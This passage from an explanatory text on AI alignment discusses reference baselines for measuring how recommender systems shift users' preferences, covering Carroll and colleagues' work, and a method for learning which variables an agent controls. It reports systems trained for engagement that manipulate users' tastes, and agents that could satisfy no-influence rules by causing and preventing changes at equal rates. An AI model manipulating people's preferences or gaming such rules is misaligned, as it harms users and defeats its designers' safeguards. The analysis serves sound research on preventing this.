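Their alternative is natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the changes that would occur if the user knew about all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one who receives random recommendations. Let xₜ be the item the user picks at step t, uₜ their tastes at that point, and nₜ the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. The distance is

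D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · nₜ]

This measures how much more the user likes what they pick than their "natural" self would have liked it. They tested the idea on simulated users, comparing a system trained only for engagement with one also trained to please the user's initial and natural selves:

| Engagement measured by | Trained for engagement only | Trained with both references |
|---|---|---|
| Actual tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
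| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only system ended up showing people things that their earlier selves wouldn't have wanted. The extra terms fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Some of the improvement was built in, because the second system was optimizing all three rows. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately chose a setting where a system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

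The natural reference allows people to change, so it removes the reason to hold them at their initial tastes, but it doesn't guarantee that there is no interference. D can fall below zero when the natural self would have liked the items more than the actual user does, so the proof for ordinary deviation measures doesn't apply. D also covers only the items the user picked. If a system showed someone nothing but football and their love of opera faded, D would not include that loss. Random recommendations also influence the simulated users, who adapt their tastes to what they expect to be offered.

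In a follow-up, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a policy of doing nothing instead. They define the natural evolution of a person's preferences as the probability distribution over how those preferences develop under that policy, and count any departure from it as influence. Their examples show how difficult the choice of reference is:

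- Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and by chance stops being one. A system that serves his initial preferences has a reason to draw him back in.
- Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he would go on dreaming, so a system that serves his natural preferences has a reason to push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable.

They also consider forbidding influence by requiring that people's preferences have the same distribution as if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal policy. The rule would also stop a tutor or a therapy chatbot from helping anyone change for the better. And because it compares only probabilities, it has the same weakness that lets an agent block the visitor and break the vase itself 10% of the time. A system could satisfy the rule by preventing some changes of mind and causing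 others at the same rate.

### Learning what the agent can affect

All of these proposals need some knowledge of which changes the agent causes. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) have an agent find this out by experiment. Their aim is to help agents learn faster by ignoring irrelevant observations, not to prevent side effects. The agent records 80 runs under a simple scripted policy and 80 in which it acts at random. A statistical test then compares the two sets, one observed variable at a time. If a variable behaves differently when the actions are random, the agent can affect it.

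The method's precision and recall both averaged 0.95 across 12 simulated control settings with up to 100 irrelevant variables. It also remained accurate when a hidden cause influenced both the agent's actions and the irrelevant variables. Methods based only on correlation did much worse in that case, because they classified correlations produced by the shared cause as control.

A designer could use the result to decide which variables belong in an impact penalty. The test might also help with chaotic systems such as the weather. A robot's movements change the weather, but a few hundred runs wouldn't reveal in which direction, so the test would probably leave the weather out. The robot would then no longer incur a penalty for every step it takes.

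Limiting the penalty to variables that the agent can affect does almost nothing to prevent interference. A variable that the agent can't affect adds the same penalty whatever the agent does, so it never gave the agent a reason to interfere. The agent can affect the plate of sushi, so the plate stays in the penalty, and the designer still has to predict where the plate would have gone if the agent had left it alone.

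Liu and colleagues' own experiments with partly controllable variables make the gap clear. They built variables of the form

xₜ₊₁ = α · g(sₜ, aₜ) + (1 − α) · zₜ

where g depends on the state and the agent's action, and z runs its own course. The test reliably flagged these variables as controllable once α reached about 0.05. A baseline would need to know the z part, which makes up nearly all of such a variable, but the test gives only a yes or a no. Getting even that answer takes 32,000 steps, half of them random. This is cheap in a simulator, but a robot that tried it in a restaurant would probably break a few plates.
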